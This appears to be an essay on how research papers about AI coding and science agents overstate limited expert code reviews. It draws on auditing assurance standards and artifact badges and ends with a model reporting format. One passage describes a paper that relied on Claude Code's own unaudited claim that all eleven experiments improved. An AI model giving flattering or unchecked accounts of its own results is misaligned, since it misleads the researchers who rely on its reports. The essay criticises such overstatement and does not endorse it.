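The CodeDistiller abstract mentions "domain-expert evaluation on 250 materials science repositories" and gives the best model's success rate as 74%. The expert looked at examples from only 50 of those repositories, but a reader of the abstract would probably conclude that the review covered all 250 and found about 185 that worked. Jansen and colleagues scaled the result up from the 50 and explain this in a note to the results table, but they call the review a time-restricted proxy only in the limitations section, after the conclusion. They don't state whether a second person checked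 any of the verdicts, or whether the expert was one of the authors.

The CodeScientist abstract is more informative. It reports 19 discoveries, "6 of which were judged" at least minimally sound and incrementally novel after outside review, code review and attempts to repeat the results. Readers can tell that these are judgements and roughly what they are based on, but would still come away thinking the system had made six discoveries. Jansen and colleagues use the more careful term "candidate discoveries" only later, and explain it only in the limitations section. They also write in their list of contributions that outside reviewers "validated" the results, though those reviewers had seen only the papers.

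Li and colleagues give no success rate in the abstract of their field report, which they call exploratory. A reader of the abstract would conclude that coding agents hold "great promise" and that the main open question is who looks after the resulting software, because "responsibility and ownership" are the only specific concerns mentioned there. In the body, however, they name validation and scientific correctness as the bottleneck. They do put one important caveat in the right place, explaining before any results that they did not reproduce every benchmark and that the numbers are the contributors' own.

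The remaining paper has the weakest evidence of the four, but one sentence in its abstract has the most exact wording. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) had Claude Code try to beat the published results of eleven algorithms. The abstract states that "Claude Code reported that all eleven experiments yielded improvements". An attentive reader would notice that the agent is the only source for this claim. But Suwannik treats the improvements as real in the next sentence, and writes in the introduction and conclusion that the pipeline "achieved improvements" in every case. In the discussion, Suwannik explains that nobody audited the code line by line or ran it outside Claude Code, and calls the results preliminary. One of the eleven results also came from a simplified simulator used in place of the original paper's proprietary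 one.

All four papers disclose the limits of their checks somewhere. The CodeDistiller figure is probably the most likely to mislead, because it is a precise percentage of a group, most of which the expert didn't see. People who quote such a figure rarely quote the limitations section with it, so the main qualification belongs in the same sentence as the number.

### What assurance levels, badges and certificates certify

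Auditors use different wording to report thorough and limited checks. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers checks on matters other than past financial statements, such as whether a company has complied with a law.

For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of approving a seriously wrong statement acceptably low. The auditor then states a positive conclusion, such as "in our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects" with the law. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states a negative conclusion, such as that, based on the work done, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the entity has not complied.

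A time-restricted review of code resembles limited assurance, so it would naturally conclude that the expert found no error. But someone who had glanced at the code for ten seconds could truthfully write the same thing. The IAASB therefore requires limited assurance to be meaningful, which means it should raise readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. The auditor also has to describe the work, ordinarily in more detail than for reasonable assurance, because readers can't interpret a report that nothing wrong was found without knowing what the auditor did. The description must state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance, and it may name procedures that a fuller check would have included.

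Two other auditing rules would suit code reviews. First, an auditor may give separate conclusions on different aspects of the same subject, at different levels of assurance. An expert could likewise state that a program ran, which a log can confirm, but say only that they found no sign its output was wrong. Second, an auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw, even if they have found nothing wrong. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Supplemental Guidance* (2025), on sustainability reports, includes a model limited-assurance report in which the auditor declines to give a conclusion, whereas CodeDistiller's expert could answer only yes or no.

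The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, defines a set of badges for checked code. Sysartifacts' *Badges*, a guide for researchers who submit code to conferences, gives the definitions. At SPLASH, a programming conference, the badges appear on the first page of a paper. *CODECHECK* (Nüst and Eglen, 2021) describes a scheme in which a second researcher runs the code behind a paper and writes a certificate. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022) provides a standard form, HEDS, for studies in which people rate the output of language systems.

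| Label | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The code is in a permanent public archive | Whether it runs, since nobody has to evaluate it |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | A committee found the code documented, consistent, complete and usable, with appropriate evidence of verification and validation | Whether the paper's results are right |
| Results Reproduced | Another team obtained the main results, partly with the authors' own materials | Whether the method is right |
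| CODECHECK certificate | Another person ran the code and obtained the stated outputs | Whether the algorithm suits the research question |
| HEDS form | Nothing; researchers record how they ran an evaluation | Whether the ratings are right |

None of these labels certifies that code is correct. A program with a silent error can earn even "Results Reproduced", which sounds the strongest. Sysartifacts' *Available Badges* explains that a committee awards this label when its own results fit the main claims within an allowed tolerance.

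A CODECHECK usually takes two to five hours, not counting computing time, and tests only whether the code produces the claimed output. If the outputs don't match, the author can repair the code and the checker tries again (Eglen and Nüst, 2026, *CODECHECK*), so a certificate doesn't show that the code worked the first time. The certificate includes copies of the new outputs and a free-form description of what the checker did, so readers can judge the check for themselves.

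The short names of these labels can also mislead. In 2020 ACM swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated". According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, it didn't change documents that already had badges, so readers have to know which definitions apply. Nüst and Eglen use "verification" in a weaker sense than many computational scientists do, to mean checking only that code generates its claimed output. On its *CODECHECK* page, the data repository 4TU.ResearchData offers a "Code Works" badge for successful checks but warns that the check doesn't assess scientific correctness.

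Nüst and Eglen acknowledge that a badge can confuse people about the extent of a check. The IAASB sensibly allows an auditor to use a symbol only if a written report is readily available with it.

### What should the report contain?

A report on a time-restricted review needs roughly ten pieces of information. HEDS already asks for many of them.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
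| Who reviewed the code, and any ties to the authors | People who built a system know where it tends to fail, but they also want it to succeed |
| The time limit and the time used per program | Reviewers find more errors with more time, and those who reach the limit may not have finished |
| The material the reviewer saw | Invented data may show only in the code, and an impossible density only in the results |
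| Whether anyone ran the code, and on what input | Running it again on the same input repeats its mistakes |
| The exact questions and possible answers | "Correct" can mean that the code ran or that its output is right |
| How the team chose the programs | Programs that an LLM judge has already passed aren't typical of all attempts |
| What the team hid from the reviewer (blinding) | A reviewer who knows that a judge passed a program may expect to pass it too |
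| Agreement between reviewers | With only one reviewer, nobody can tell how much the verdicts depend on that person |
| Numbers of passes, fails and undecided cases, with an interval | Nobody can work out the sample size from a percentage |
| Checks that nobody did | Readers may otherwise assume that someone did them |

A report should say more about reviewers' independence than yes or no. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) replaced one broad question about raters with four: whether they are experts in the field, whether they were paid, whether the authors already knew them, and whether any of them are authors. A team can disclose such ties briefly. For three early certificates, CODECHECK's public register notes that one member of the project wrote the code and another checked it.

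Hiring an outside expert doesn't make the authors less responsible for what they claim. Under the IAASB's rules, an auditor who mentions an expert must not imply that the expert's involvement reduces the auditor's own responsibility. The board has since amended its standards on outside experts, and the new rules start on 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2026).

A time limit also means little unless readers know how reviewers used their time. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists questions for researchers to answer before they run a study, including how freely raters can choose when and how fast they work. For code, the most useful figures are the average time per review and the number of reviews that reached the limit.

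The exact question reviewers are asked matters because every reviewer lets some faults pass. CodeScientist's outside reviewers could choose "minor concerns", a rating that Jansen and colleagues counted as sound. In their own code review, Jansen and colleagues also disregarded departures from good practice that were unlikely to invalidate a result, such as testing on the training set when the method hadn't used that set to fit anything. Both choices are defensible, and readers can allow for them because the paper states them.

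Belz and Thomson ask for the method used to measure agreement and the resulting score, and they separate agreement between raters from one rater's consistency with their own earlier verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts, a team can also publish the counts behind the score without extra work. It should take these counts before the reviewers discuss their differences, because they will agree more afterwards.

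### A model report for a review of 50 programs

Suppose a team has built an agent that writes programs to work out crystal structures from X-ray data, and an expert has reviewed 50 of them. A team that wanted to impress might write:

> Domain experts verified that our agent writes correct crystallography code 76% of the time.

A careful team could describe the same review like this:

> An independent crystallographer spent at most 30 minutes reviewing each of 50 randomly chosen programs and, for 38 of them (76%; 95% interval from sampling alone, 63% to 86%), found no error that could change the reported structure. We did not measure how many faulty programs would pass such a review.

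The methods section would then contain this paragraph:

> The agent wrote one program for each of 240 tasks. We drew 50 programs at random from all 240, including any that had crashed. The reviewer has worked in X-ray crystallography for eight years, had no part in building the agent and was paid by the hour. She had up to 30 minutes per program, took 22 minutes on average and reached the limit on 11 programs. She saw the task, the code, the log, the results and the figures, but not the agent's own summary or the verdict of our LLM judge. She could rerun a program on its original input and did so for 17. Asked "Did you find an error that could change the reported structure?", she answered no for 38 programs, yes for 9 and unable to judge for 3. A second crystallographer, who used to work with one of us, independently reviewed a random 20 of the 50 under the same rules. Both reviewers answered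 no for 13 of these programs, only the first answered no for 3, only the second answered no for 1, and neither answered no for 3. Our percentages use the first reviewer's verdicts. Nobody tried the programs on new inputs, compared their output with published structures or examined the libraries they call. The repository contains every verdict, comment and review time.

The 76% in the overstated version is accurate, but most of the wording around it is too strong. The verdicts came from one expert, not several. She looked for errors and often found none, which is a weaker result than verifying that the code is correct. "Of the time" also implies that the figure applies to the agent's work in general, when the sample came from one set of 240 tasks.

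Readers can also do their own calculations from the longer version. If the three undecided programs had all passed, the pass rate would have been 82%. Counting "yes" and "unable to judge" together as not passing, the two reviewers agreed on 16 of 20 programs (80%), with a kappa of 0.47. The first reviewer passed 16 of the 20 and the second passed 14, so the headline figure comes from the slightly more lenient reviewer.

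### Is this much detail worth it?

Calling a review a proxy tells readers nothing by itself, because every evaluation is a proxy. Even exhaustive verification depends on reference answers that may be wrong. If every team adds "time-restricted proxy evaluation" to its limitations section, readers will soon skip the phrase.

But proxies differ in how much they miss, and readers can estimate this only from the details of the review. One test of a sentence about a review is whether it would have to change if the review had been different. The "good-faith effort" that Jansen and colleagues describe would fit almost any review, whereas "at most 30 minutes, with no new inputs" would fit few. Auditors accept that even reasonable assurance leaves some risk of error, but they still tell readers which of the two levels of assurance they provided.

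The other objection is that detailed reporting takes more effort than it is worth. The version of HEDS that Shimorina and Belz published has 29 questions about the experiment and 17 more for each quality that people rate. CodeDistiller's expert answered three questions about each example, so the form for that review would have 80 questions. Early users found most of the form straightforward, but still found it a considerable burden to complete. Shimorina and Belz concede that researchers have little incentive to fill it in, because the benefit goes mainly to later research, and they planned a shorter version that would take half the effort.

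In the 2025 version, Belz and Thomson instead split seven of the questions into more specific ones and added two. They believe the benefits far outweigh the effort, which falls with practice. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, though, and they designed the form.

Most teams can report a code review properly without an 80-question form. The model methods paragraph is about 210 words long, and the team would already know nearly everything in it or could record it during the review. Most of the extra work comes from the second reviewer, whose twenty reviews at 22 minutes each add about seven hours, or 40%, to the expert time. A team that can't spare the time can state that one person gave all the verdicts.

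A more accurate abstract needn't be much longer. CodeDistiller's main result could read: "An LLM judge passed the best model's examples for 189 of 250 repositories, and in a time-restricted review of 50 of them, an expert found that 49 appeared correct." That is one word longer than the original sentence up to the 74% figure.

Many teams will probably leave out the number of programs reviewed, the time per program and the checks nobody did unless journals and conferences require this information, because reporting it is work for the authors that mostly benefits other people. Such a requirement would add only a sentence or two to most papers.
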